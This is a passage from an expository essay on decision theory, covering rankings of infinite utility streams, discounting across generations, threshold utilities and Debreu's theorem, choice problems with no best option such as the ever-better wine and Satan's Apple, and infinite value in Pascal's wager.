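The overtaking criterion, which dates from work by Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965, compares running totals instead of averages:

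x ≻ y exactly when there is a time T such that x₁ + … + x_t > y₁ + … + y_t for every t > T.

In other words, x is better if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The total of (2, 2, 2, …) exceeds that of (1, 1, 1, …) by t after t periods. The total of (1, 1, 1, …) exceeds that of (0, 1, 1, …) by exactly 1 from the start, so the criterion ranks the first stream higher even though their long-run averages are equal. It still cannot rank (1, −2, 3, −4, …) against (0, 0, 0, …), because the stream with the higher total changes every period.

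The criterion can prefer one stream to another even when its lead shrinks toward zero. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, compares (1, 0, 0, …) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …). Both streams add up to 1, but the first is ahead by 1/2ᵗ after t periods, so the criterion prefers it. Lauwers regards this as a kind of impatience. Another common version of the criterion avoids this preference by requiring the lead to stay above some fixed positive amount.

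A third rule, the patient limit, uses a discount factor δ but lets it approach 1. It ranks x above y if x has the higher discounted sum for every δ below 1 that is close enough to 1. This rule does rank the alternating stream above a stream of zeros, because the discounted sum 1 − 2δ + 3δ² − … equals 1/(1 + δ)², which approaches 1/4. Zame lists the patient limit among the rules that treat periods equally. As he writes it, however, it prefers (1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, …), because delaying the 1 by a period lowers the discounted sum for every δ below 1. As with overtaking, we could remove this preference by requiring a lead that does not shrink to zero.

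### Hyperreal sums

These rules compare two streams but do not give either one a value. Ord assigns each stream a finite or infinite hyperreal number and ranks streams by those numbers. Marcus Pivato had explored the same approach in a 2008 working paper.

Each hyperreal number is represented by an endless sequence of real numbers. For a utility stream, Ord uses the sequence of running totals. The totals of (1, 1, 1, …) are 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence represents an infinite number called ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so doubling ω gives 2, 4, 6, …, which are the totals of (2, 2, 2, …). That stream is therefore worth 2ω. The totals of (0, 1, 1, …) are 0, 1, 2, …, so that stream is worth ω − 1. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents 1/ω, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

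Different sequences can represent the same number. They do so if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and one hyperreal exceeds another if its entries are greater at a large set of positions. The large sets must obey four rules:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- A set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
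- For any set of positions, either that set or the set of all remaining positions is large, but not both.

A collection of large sets that obeys these rules is called a free ultrafilter. The last rule ensures that we can compare any two hyperreals, but it also forces some arbitrary choices. For example, the odd-numbered positions and the even-numbered positions both leave out infinitely many others, so the first rule does not make either set large. A free ultrafilter must include exactly one of them, and infinitely many other choices must be consistent with this one. Nobody can write down all these choices, and the proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on set theory's axiom of choice, which lets us select one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even when no rule specifies which member to take.

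The choice of ultrafilter determines whether the alternating stream, whose totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, is infinitely better or infinitely worse than nothing. If the set of odd positions is large, the totals represent the same number as 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, …, because the two sequences agree at every odd position, and the stream is worth ω/2 + 1/2. If the set of even positions is large, the stream is worth −ω/2.

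Ord prefers to accept a claim about such a sum only if it holds on every ultrafilter, rather than pick one ultrafilter or declare the sum undefined. It is then indeterminate whether the alternating stream is better than nothing, but adding 7 to one of its terms definitely makes it better by exactly 7. He also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them contain the set of odd positions, the average value of the stream is 1/4, which matches the patient limit. But he has no satisfactory definition of such an average.

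On Ord's approach, a stream x is better than a stream y exactly when x overtakes y. If x overtakes y, its totals are higher than those of y at all but finitely many positions. These positions form a large set on every free ultrafilter, so x has the higher value on every one. If x does not overtake y, the total of y is at least as high at infinitely many positions. Some free ultrafilter makes that set of positions large, and on that ultrafilter x does not have the higher value.

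The hyperreals therefore add information about how much better one stream is than another. Raising the good in every period by c increases the value by cω, while raising it in a single period increases the value by c. The stream (1, 2, 4, …) is worth 2^ω − 1. A stream with one unit of good in each square-numbered period and none in the others is worth √ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of ω. Ord can also average these values over gambles, so an even chance of (2, 2, 2, …) or nothing is worth ω, the same as (1, 1, 1, …) for certain.

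Critics could call this a complicated notation for how fast totals grow. Ord has some sympathy with this objection, but points out that we could also describe π as the limit of a sequence of fractions, yet mathematics is much easier if we treat it as a number. The comparison is fair when all ultrafilters agree but less convincing when they disagree, because every construction of the real numbers gives the same π.

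Ord lists several other limits of his method:

- Nothing special justifies stopping the sum at ω. Stopping at ω/2 would also include every finite period, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal at which to stop.
- If good arrives continuously, the method looks only at the totals at whole-numbered times. A running total of 1 − cos(2πt) is zero at all of these times and rises to 2 between them, yet its hyperreal value is 0.
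- The method cannot add up a stream whose individual terms are infinite. An endless stream with ω in each period seems to be worth ω × ω = ω². But (1, 3, 5, …) has running totals of 1, 4, 9, … and is also worth ω², although it is worse in every period.

Delays can also have surprisingly large effects. Inserting an empty period at the start of (1, 2, 3, …) gives (0, 1, 2, …), which is worth ω less. Taking 1 unit of good away from every period of the original stream gives the same result, and that must make it worse, so the drop in value need not reflect a bias against later times, even though it looks like one.

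### Improving one period and reordering the rest

Many of these judgements rest on two principles. Under Strong Pareto, a stream is better than another if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. Under Finite Anonymity, rearranging the utilities in finitely many periods leaves a stream equally good. Long-run averages violate Strong Pareto because (0, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) have the same average. Overtaking and hyperreal sums satisfy both principles. They satisfy Finite Anonymity because a finite rearrangement changes no running total after the last period it affects.

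It may seem fairer to allow infinite rearrangements too, but these conflict with Strong Pareto. Take the streams

x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …).

The streams x and y differ only in period 2, where y is better, so Strong Pareto makes y better overall. But both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange x into y by moving the nth 1 in x to the place of the nth 1 in y, for every n, and doing the same with the 0s. If rearrangement never matters, x and y are equally good, which contradicts Strong Pareto.

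Even a much weaker principle, that a stream is better if it is better in every period, conflicts with treating infinite rearrangements of a stream as equally good. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, presents an example by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel. The periods lie on a line in the order …, 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, … and have the values …, 1/5, 1/3, 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅚, …, which increase from left to right. Moving every value one place to the left gives every period more than it had before, even though the values are the same ones in a different order.

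Unlimited rearrangement by itself also implies that a stream in which 99 of every 100 periods are good is exactly as good as one in which only 1 of every 100 is. This seems a strong reason to give up unlimited rearrangement rather than Strong Pareto.

Lauwers describes one intermediate position, which allows infinitely many rearrangements as long as they stay within blocks of a fixed length. It makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equally good, because swapping the two periods in each pair turns one into the other. It is compatible with Strong Pareto but conflicts with stationarity, the principle that removing a shared first period leaves a preference unchanged. The streams (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) are equally good because they also differ only by swaps within pairs. By stationarity, they must remain equally good after we remove the first 0 from each, which leaves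 (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping within pairs turns the second of these into (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is worse than (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) in the first period and the same in every other, so Strong Pareto rules out the tie.

### Why a complete ranking is out of reach

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued utility function can respect both principles, even with finite rearrangements only. Streams of 0s and 1s are enough to show why. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in period n if qₙ is less than r and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1. By Strong Pareto, y(r) is better than x(r).

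If s is a real number greater than r, the stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does and in infinitely many other periods. If necessary, we can move the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those periods, which by Finite Anonymity leaves y(r) as good as before. Strong Pareto then makes x(s) better than y(r). A utility function u would therefore give every r an interval from u(x(r)) to u(y(r)), and these intervals would not overlap. Each interval would contain a rational number that no other does. But we can list all the rational numbers, while no list contains all the real numbers between 0 and 1, so there are not enough rationals for the intervals.

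An agent who satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a real-valued utility for every outcome, so this result implies that she cannot also satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity if her possible outcomes include all endless streams of 0s and 1s. Overtaking satisfies both principles but violates completeness. Ranking streams by their hyperreal sums, with a fixed ultrafilter, satisfies completeness but violates the continuity axiom. A gamble with any positive real chance p of (1, 1, 1, …), and (0, 0, 0, …) otherwise, is worth pω. This exceeds 1, the value of (1, 0, 0, …), so no such gamble is exactly as good as that stream.

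Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already shown in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. He began with the pairs of streams that the two principles together can rank, those in which rearranging finitely many values of one stream makes it at least as good as the other in every period. He then extended this partial ranking to a complete one using a general theorem. That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, so the proof does not show how the complete ranking orders the remaining pairs.

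Zame proved that this reliance is unavoidable. He replaced the axiom of choice with the weaker axiom of dependent choice, which allows an endless sequence of selections, each depending on the ones before, and is enough for almost all of formal economics. With only this axiom and the usual rules of set theory, nobody can prove that a complete ranking with both properties exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking by a formula and prove that it has both properties. His proof shows that any such ranking would produce a set of numbers to which we cannot consistently assign a length, and, given a standard further assumption, there are consistent versions of set theory without such sets.

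Zame also claimed that any ranking satisfying Finite Anonymity leaves almost all pairs of streams tied or incomparable. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) disproved this in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* by slightly modifying Svensson's argument. They obtained a complete ranking in which two streams are tied only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, which almost never happens for randomly chosen streams. The error does not affect Zame's other theorems, and we still can't describe such a ranking explicitly.

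Lauwers reached a similar conclusion with a different proof that uses only streams of 0s and 1s and a weaker Pareto principle, which applies to improvements in infinitely many periods. Take an increasing list of dates n₁, n₂, n₃, …. One stream has 1s from n₁ until just before n₂, from n₃ until just before n₄, and so on. The other has 1s in the gaps between those blocks. Lauwers classifies the list according to whether the second stream is better. He shows that we can always reverse the classification by deleting suitable dates from the list while keeping infinitely many. This makes the classification a non-Ramsey set, whose existence cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. So a ranking that satisfies Finite Anonymity and this Pareto principle either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description.

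The levels of good possible in a single period also matter. Suppose they are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … and we require only that a stream be better when it is better in every period. We can then rank streams by their worst period, which gives a complete and explicit ranking that ignores the order of the periods. This fails if good can take any value from 0 to 1, because (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) has no worst period. Dubey (2011) showed that an explicit ranking under this weaker principle exists exactly when the set of levels has no subset ordered like the integers (…, −1, 0, 1, …). The same sets permit a real-valued utility function.

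With other principles, a ranking can be represented by a real-valued function and still not be explicit. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026), which studies rankings that favour equality between generations, notes that proving such a function exists may itself involve the axiom of choice.

How much this matters depends on which streams the agent needs to compare. The theorems concern rankings of all endless streams, including very irregular ones. If every stream eventually settles at a constant level, overtaking can rank them all, provided that streams count as tied when their running totals are eventually equal. The stream with the higher final level ranks higher. If the final levels are the same, the difference between the running totals eventually stops changing, and the stream with the larger total from then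 on ranks higher.

### What discounting buys and costs

A discounted sum avoids these difficulties by violating Finite Anonymity. The table compares it with the undiscounted rules, using a discount factor of 0.99 and a first-period weight of 1.

| Streams | Long-run average | Overtaking | Hyperreal sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) | First better | First better | First better by ω | 200 and 100 |
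| (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) | Equal | First better | First better by 1 | 100 and 99 |
| (1, −2, 3, −4, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) | No verdict | No verdict | Depends on the ultrafilter | 0.25 and 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | Equal | No verdict | First better by 1 or equal, depending on the ultrafilter | 50.25 and 49.75 |

If the good in each period stays within fixed limits, the discounted sum is an explicit formula that ranks all streams, satisfies Strong Pareto and is compatible with all four axioms.

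Discounting makes the distant future hardly count. If the good in each period lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 periods is worth at most 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004. An advantage of 0.01 in discounted value over the first 1,000 periods therefore outweighs anything that could happen afterwards. Graciela Chichilnisky calls this property a dictatorship of the present.

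Lauwers illustrates a drawback of discounting with a forest. If every generation cuts moderately, each receives a utility of 0.25. Alternatively, the first n generations can hold back and receive 0.1 each, and the next n can cut as much as possible and receive 1 each. This destroys the forest, so all later generations receive nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and n = 79, destroying the forest is equivalent to receiving about 0.30 in every generation, so the discounted sum favours it. Overtaking favours keeping the forest, because the total utility from doing so is higher from generation 348 onward.

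The choice of discount rate also has large effects. Lauwers reports figures by Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber showing that, to justify investing a dollar now, the return after 200 periods must be about $16 at a discount rate of 1.4% per period and about $206 at 2.7%.

Equal treatment can be just as hard to accept, because a tiny permanent gain can then justify any finite sacrifice. Compare (1, 1, 1, …) with (−1000, 1.001, 1.001, …). In the second stream, the first generation loses 1,001 units and each later one gains 0.001. After about a million periods, the second stream's total becomes permanently higher, so the overtaking criterion ranks it above the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the permanent gain has a present value of only about 0.1 units for the first generation.

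The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it wrong to demand such sacrifices of any generation. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) describe him as accepting, perhaps reluctantly, Koopmans's argument that equal treatment is incompatible with a satisfactory ranking. Koopmans preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations equally, but said in his Nobel lecture that denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption was "perhaps a pity, but not a sin". This defence works best if later generations will be richer anyway, and Lauwers points out that it is much weaker if growth gives way to decline.

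Chichilnisky proposed a compromise that adds a separate term for the long run to a weighted sum over periods, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone can determine every comparison. But the weights depend on dates, so swapping two periods can still change the value of a stream. The long-run term in her theorem also has no explicit description if it must apply to every bounded stream. We could replace it with the lim inf of the stream, the lowest level that its values keep returning to or approaching, but the lim inf is not additive. It is 0 for both (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), but 1 for their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, …).

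## Utility that jumps, and decisions with no best option

Endless streams are hard to rank because they contain infinitely many amounts to add up. But a utility function can also be unusual when the outcome is a single finite amount. Suppose a traveller needs $100 for the last ticket home and has no other use for money tonight. If she ends up with x dollars, her utility is

u(x) = 1 if x ≥ 100, and u(x) = 0 if x < 100.

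Her utility stays at 0 right up to the threshold and jumps to 1 there, without passing through any value in between.

### Betting to reach a threshold

The traveller's expected utility is 1 × P(x ≥ 100) + 0 × P(x < 100), which is her chance of ending up with at least $100. Like the agent in the exam example, she satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, even though her average winnings do not affect her choices.

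If she has $50, she will accept a bet with a 20% chance of winning $50 and an 80% chance of losing $50. She loses $30 on average, but her expected utility rises from 0 to 0.2. If she has $100, she will refuse a bet with a 99% chance of winning $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1. She would gain almost $990 on average, but her expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.99.

The threshold also affects how much she should stake at a time. Suppose she starts with $50 and can keep betting at even odds until she has $100 or nothing. She wins each bet with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. If she stakes $50/k each time, her chance of reaching $100 is 1/(1 + (q/p)^k). When p is 0.4, staking everything at once gives her a 40% chance, $10 stakes give her about 12%, and $1 stakes about one in 640 million. She should therefore stake everything at once when the odds are unfavourable, because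 a long series of small bets would almost certainly ruin her. When p is 0.6, smaller stakes are better, and betting $10 at a time instead of $50 raises her chance from 60% to 88%.

Some of this behaviour comes from the flat stretches of the function rather than the jump. Suppose every dollar adds utility and reaching $100 adds a bonus, so that v(x) = x below 100 and x + 50 from 100 upwards. An agent with this utility and $90 will still accept an even chance of winning $10 or losing $15. The bet loses $2.50 on average, but its expected utility is 112.5, compared with 90 for keeping the money. With $100, however, the agent will risk $1 for a 99% chance of $1,000. The traveller refuses that bet only because money above the threshold is worth nothing to her.

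### How uncertainty smooths the jump

People often can't choose an exact result. Suppose the traveller chooses among plans whose results follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 10. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Her chance of reaching the threshold, and so her expected utility, is

P(x ≥ 100) = Φ((m − 100)/10).

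This rises smoothly with m, even though u still jumps. The table also gives her expected utility for a smaller and a larger standard deviation.

| Mean result | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

With a standard deviation of 10, raising the mean from 100 to 101 adds about 0.04 to the traveller's expected utility, and raising it from 120 to 121 adds about 0.005. A small improvement therefore has a small positive value at every mean. She prefers a larger standard deviation when her mean is below 100 and a smaller one when it is above. As the standard deviation shrinks, the curve of expected utility against the mean steepens towards the original step.

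Some kinds of uncertainty don't remove the jump. If a coin toss adds 10 to the result or subtracts 10 from it, her expected utility is 0 for planned results below 90, 0.5 from 90 up to 110, and 1 from 110 up. The coin only replaces one large jump with two smaller ones. The normal distribution smooths the jump completely because it gives no single result a positive probability.

### Limits and Debreu's theorem

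The jump has its full effect when the traveller can get an exact amount for certain. The sure amounts 100 − 1/n, which are $99, $99.50, $99.67 and so on, approach $100 as n grows, but their utilities are all 0, while the utility of $100 is 1. Amounts just below $100 are therefore not almost as good as $100, although we usually expect a close enough approximation to an outcome to be almost as good as the outcome itself. This problem doesn't arise for amounts that approach $100 from above, because the amounts 100 + 1/n all have utility 1.

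If money comes only in whole cents, any sequence of amounts that approaches $100 eventually reaches it, so the function has no jump in the mathematical sense. But $99.99 still has utility 0 and $100 still has utility 1, so the traveller bets as she did before. A jump hardly differs from a very steep rise for choices between ordinary gambles, though the difference matters when we take limits.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when preferences over sure outcomes have a continuous utility function. He assumed that the set of outcomes is connected, meaning it can't be divided into two separate open parts, and that some countable list of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to every outcome. Amounts of money meet both conditions if they can take any value from 0 upwards. As Hosoya states the theorem, a complete and transitive preference on such a set has a continuous utility function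 exactly when limits preserve the preference. For money, this means that if the amounts xₙ and yₙ converge to x and y, and each xₙ is at least as good as yₙ, then x is at least as good as y.

The proof depends on the ranking having no gaps. If x is better than y, every outcome is worse than x or better than y. Because preferences are preserved in limits, the outcomes worse than x and the outcomes better than y each form an open set. Together these sets cover the whole set of outcomes, which is connected, so they must overlap, and some outcome on the countable list lies strictly between x and y. We can therefore assign fractions to the listed outcomes in order of preference and give every other outcome the number that fits its place among them.

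Debreu's theorem concerns ordinal utility, and relabelling an ordinal function can remove some jumps. The function v, with its bonus of 50 at $100, ranks sure amounts exactly as the continuous function x does, since both increase with money. Subtracting 50 from v for every amount of $100 or more removes the jump. No relabelling can make the traveller's step function continuous, because her preferences are themselves discontinuous. She considers $0 as good as every amount 100 − 1/n but worse than $100, even though those amounts approach $100 as n grows.

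If v is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, we can't remove its jump, because we may change only its zero and unit. We can also see the jump in the agent's choices. Someone with utility v and someone with utility x rank all sure amounts the same way, but they choose differently between $99 for certain and an even chance of $90 or $100. The first prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is (90 + 150)/2 = 120 and the utility of $99 is 99. The second prefers the $99, because the gamble pays only $95 on average.

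### When a best option exists

A jump can also leave an agent with no best option. If she has finitely many options, and her preferences are complete and transitive, at least one option is as good as every other. With infinitely many options there may be no such option. When the options are amounts of one or more goods, three conditions together guarantee one:

- The options are bounded, so no amount exceeds some fixed limit.
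- They form a closed set, which means that if a sequence of options converges, its limit is also an option.
- Utility has no downward jump at a limit. If options converge to x and their utilities approach some level, x has at least that level of utility.

To see why these conditions are enough, consider a sequence of options whose utilities approach the highest level available. Because the set of options is closed and bounded, part of the sequence converges to an option x. Utility doesn't drop at x, so x reaches that level and is a best option.

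The traveller still has a best option when her utility jumps upward at $100. If she can have any amount from $0 to $200, every amount from $100 upwards is best. If she instead needs more than $100 and wants to borrow as little as possible, no amount is best. Borrowing $101 is worse than borrowing $100.50, which is worse than borrowing $100.25, and so on, but borrowing exactly $100 leaves her stranded.

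A simpler example is a walker approaching a cliff edge, who can stop at any point t from 0 to 1. Her view improves steadily until she reaches the edge at 1, where she falls, so her utility is t when t is below 1 and 0 when t = 1. Her set of options is closed and bounded, but none is best because utility drops at the edge. If she stops anywhere before the edge, stopping halfway between there and the edge would be better.

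### The ever-better wine

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) retells a well-known example that the philosopher John Pollock devised in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. Its owner has no best day to drink it, because the next day would always be better, yet if she always waits for a better day, she will never drink it.

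Suppose drinking the wine on day n has utility n/(n + 1) and never drinking it has utility 0. If we mark each day on a line at the point n/(n + 1) and put "never" at 1, utility equals position on the line until it drops to 0 at the end, so the owner faces the same problem as the walker on the cliff. She violates none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require her to be able to compare any two options but don't require any option to be best. Picking a day at random from a finite list doesn't help, because the gamble can be no better than the best day on the list.

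In real life, waiting carries risks. Suppose the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day, so it survives n days with probability 0.99ⁿ, and drinking it on day n has utility n. The expected utility of planning to drink it on day n is then n × 0.99ⁿ, which peaks at about 36.6 on days 99 and 100, so a best option exists again. This result depends on how fast the wine improves. If utility grows by 1% a day, each day of waiting multiplies expected utility by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, so the owner should drink the wine immediately. If it grows by 2% a day, the factor is 1.0098 and there is again no best day.

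We could also dismiss the puzzle because nobody has infinitely many days to choose from. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, treat a ban on such cases as a last resort because it seems ad hoc. A ban would make little practical difference, since real decisions probably always involve finitely many options, but we still wouldn't know what a theory of rational choice should recommend when no option is best.

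### Choosing when something better is always available

One reply is that the owner may choose any option that is close enough to the best conceivable result. If drinking on day n has utility n/(n + 1), day 999 has utility 0.999 and no day can reach 1. Gambles give this small difference a definite meaning. Suppose she could swap day 999 for any later day, but with a one-in-a-thousand chance of never drinking the wine. She should refuse, because the gamble is worth less than 0.999 however good the later day is. Choosing day 999 is therefore hard to call a serious mistake, since correcting it isn't worth even that small a risk.

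The reply fails if utility has no upper limit. Suppose that drinking on day n has utility n, and compare day 1,000 with day 1,000,000. The owner would give up day 1,000 for a 1% chance of day 1,000,000, which has an expected utility of 10,000. Whatever day she picks, she would make the same trade for some later day, so no day is close to the best. Arntzenius and colleagues draw the same contrast between limited and unlimited utility using a case in which God offers someone any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life rises towards a limit, "pick a large number" is useful advice, although vague. If utility is proportional to length, the advice doesn't help unless we set an arbitrary standard for what counts as large.

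Another reply is to satisfice, which means choosing something good enough. Herbert Simon used the idea to describe how people with limited powers of reasoning make decisions. The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1989 that satisficing can be rational without qualification. Simon's version doesn't help with the wine, because it takes no effort to see that tomorrow's wine is better than today's. Slote's version gives the owner a stopping point even when utility is unbounded. She could decide, for instance, to drink the wine once it is better than any she has tasted before.

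*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) raises the familiar objection that any line between good enough and not good enough is arbitrary. It also suggests interpreting a satisficer as an optimiser who ranks options only by whether they are good enough. On this interpretation, she has the traveller's step function, with a utility of 1 for every wine above the line, so each of those wines is a best option. This removes the puzzle only by changing what she wants. If she prefers better wine even above the line, the step function misdescribes her preferences, and it would also commit her to the traveller's reckless bets below the line.

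A satisficer can avoid this by saying that a choice needs no comparison to justify it, and that it is enough for the wine to be good. The philosopher Michael Stocker defends such a view. It gives the owner a reason to drink the wine, but does not explain why she should ignore her reason to wait another day.

The economist Amartya Sen proposes that an agent need not choose the best option, only one that is not worse than any other available option. This helps an agent who can't compare her options, but not the owner of the wine, who can compare every pair of days and finds each day worse than the one after it.

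The remaining reply is to accept that every choice is open to criticism. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. We can still rank the choices, so that asking for two years of life is better than asking for one. This preserves all the expected utility comparisons between the options, but it means that an agent may, through no fault of her own, have no choice that is beyond criticism.

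The reply also doesn't explain what would make the owner of the wine settle on one option. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to Buridan's ass, which will go to one of two equally attractive bales of hay rather than starve. This shows that an agent can choose without a reason for that particular choice. But the ass gives up nothing by picking the left bale, while the owner always gives up a better option. The near-best reply limits how much this matters when utility is bounded, but I see no comparable limit on what she gives up when it is unbounded, so she is left with only a ranking of her options.

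### Deciding one day at a time

So far the owner has chosen a day in advance and kept to it. Her position is worse if she can reconsider every day. Suppose that each day she does whatever is best given what she will do later. The wine will be better tomorrow, so she should wait today. The same reasoning applies every day, so she will never drink the wine. But if she knows she won't drink it later, she should drink it today. There is therefore no plan that she could both foresee and have reason to follow every day.

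Arntzenius and colleagues analyse a related case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes finitely many, she stays in the Garden of Eden, and if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece gets her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. But if she takes every piece, she is expelled.

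Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity". Taking the first n pieces gets better as n grows. These choices converge to taking every piece, which is much worse than any of them.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she need not take each piece merely because taking it is better with the others held fixed. That inference is safe only when the number of options is finite. If she decides piece by piece, she can avoid expulsion by binding herself to take, say, the first million pieces and no more. If she can't bind herself, and is sure that taking one piece won't influence her later choices, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. On their view, she then loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

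The commitment has to be extremely reliable. If Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her resolution, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. The same kind of weakness helps the owner of the wine. If she has a 0.1% chance each day of opening the bottle on impulse, she is practically certain to drink it eventually, after 1,000 days on average.

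Arntzenius and colleagues hold that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence and argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Bartha and colleagues show that agents in cases like Eve's are as vulnerable as an agent with cyclic preferences to series of trades that leave them worse off, although the preferences of agents like Eve have no obvious defect. They conclude that if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves the problem, exploitability does not prove that preferences are irrational.

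## Outcomes infinitely better or worse than others

However long the owner of the EverBetter Wine waits, each day's wine has a finite utility. But no finite number seems to capture how some people value certain things. They would not risk a life for any sum of money, or give up the smallest chance of eternal happiness for any earthly pleasure. We can try to represent these preferences with an infinite number, a ranking that puts one good strictly before another, or a larger number system. These methods can lead to different choices.

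### Why infinite value violates continuity

An agent who gives an outcome infinite value prefers any chance of it, however small, to an ordinary good for certain. This violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of the outcome makes her indifferent between the two. Giving an outcome infinitely negative value also violates the axiom, because she then rejects an otherwise better option if it carries any chance of that outcome.

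The usual defence of the axiom was that people cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. If someone who maximises expected utility accepts a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death for the $10, she considers death at most about a hundred million times as bad as gaining $10 is good, and so not infinitely bad. Even if people who cross the street are not simply ignoring the risk, this shows only that most people do not consider death infinitely bad. It does not show that an agent who did would be irrational, or that nothing else could have infinite value.

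Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, describes a patient who will die within weeks unless she has surgery, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her immediately. She prefers a few more weeks to immediate death, so continuity requires some chance of success at which she is indifferent between having the surgery and refusing it. Lehmann argues that a patient who would choose surgery at any positive chance of success is not plainly irrational. This is easy to accept if the chance is 1%, but harder if it is one in a trillion, because she would then almost certainly give up her last weeks for nothing.

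Molnar's *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) considers a similar agent, who accepts most of Savage's axioms but would not bet her life against a penny at any finite odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 1997 that rational preferences need not be continuous.

Infinite value differs from unbounded utility. The economist Robert Aumann objected to unbounded utility because it implies that, however small the chance of winning, some prize is so good that we should give up a long and happy life for a gamble between that prize and death. Lehmann points out that this objection does not apply if a long and happy life has infinite value and nothing is better. An agent's utilities can therefore have a highest value and still violate continuity.

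### Pascal's wager

The best-known argument from infinite value is Pascal's wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, Blaise Pascal apparently gives four such arguments in a single section of his *Pensées*, and the name usually refers to the third. To wager for God is to adopt, for the rest of one's life, practices that foster belief. Suppose the utilities are as follows, where only the infinite one matters to the argument:

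| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 10 |
| Wager against God | 5 | 20 |

If the probability that God exists is 0.001, wagering for God has an expected utility of 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × 10 = ∞, while wagering against has 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 20 = 19.985. Wagering for God also has the higher expected utility at any other positive probability, so the argument seems to work on everyone except people certain God does not exist. Enormous finite rewards raise a related problem called Pascal's mugging.

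This calculation uses the extended real numbers, which add ∞ and −∞ to the ordinary ones. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives the rules:

- Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞.
- Multiplying ∞ by any positive number leaves ∞.
- 0 × ∞ = 0.
- ∞ − ∞ has no value.

Multiplying an infinite utility by any positive probability gives an infinite result, so the wager does not depend on how probable God's existence is. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) shows that this same property undermines the argument, developing a point that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made in the 1980s. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Her expected utility is half of ∞ plus half of a finite number, which is ∞. It is also ∞ if she wagers for God only when a die lands on six, or only when her lottery ticket wins. Pascal's premises therefore do not require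 her to wager for God outright.

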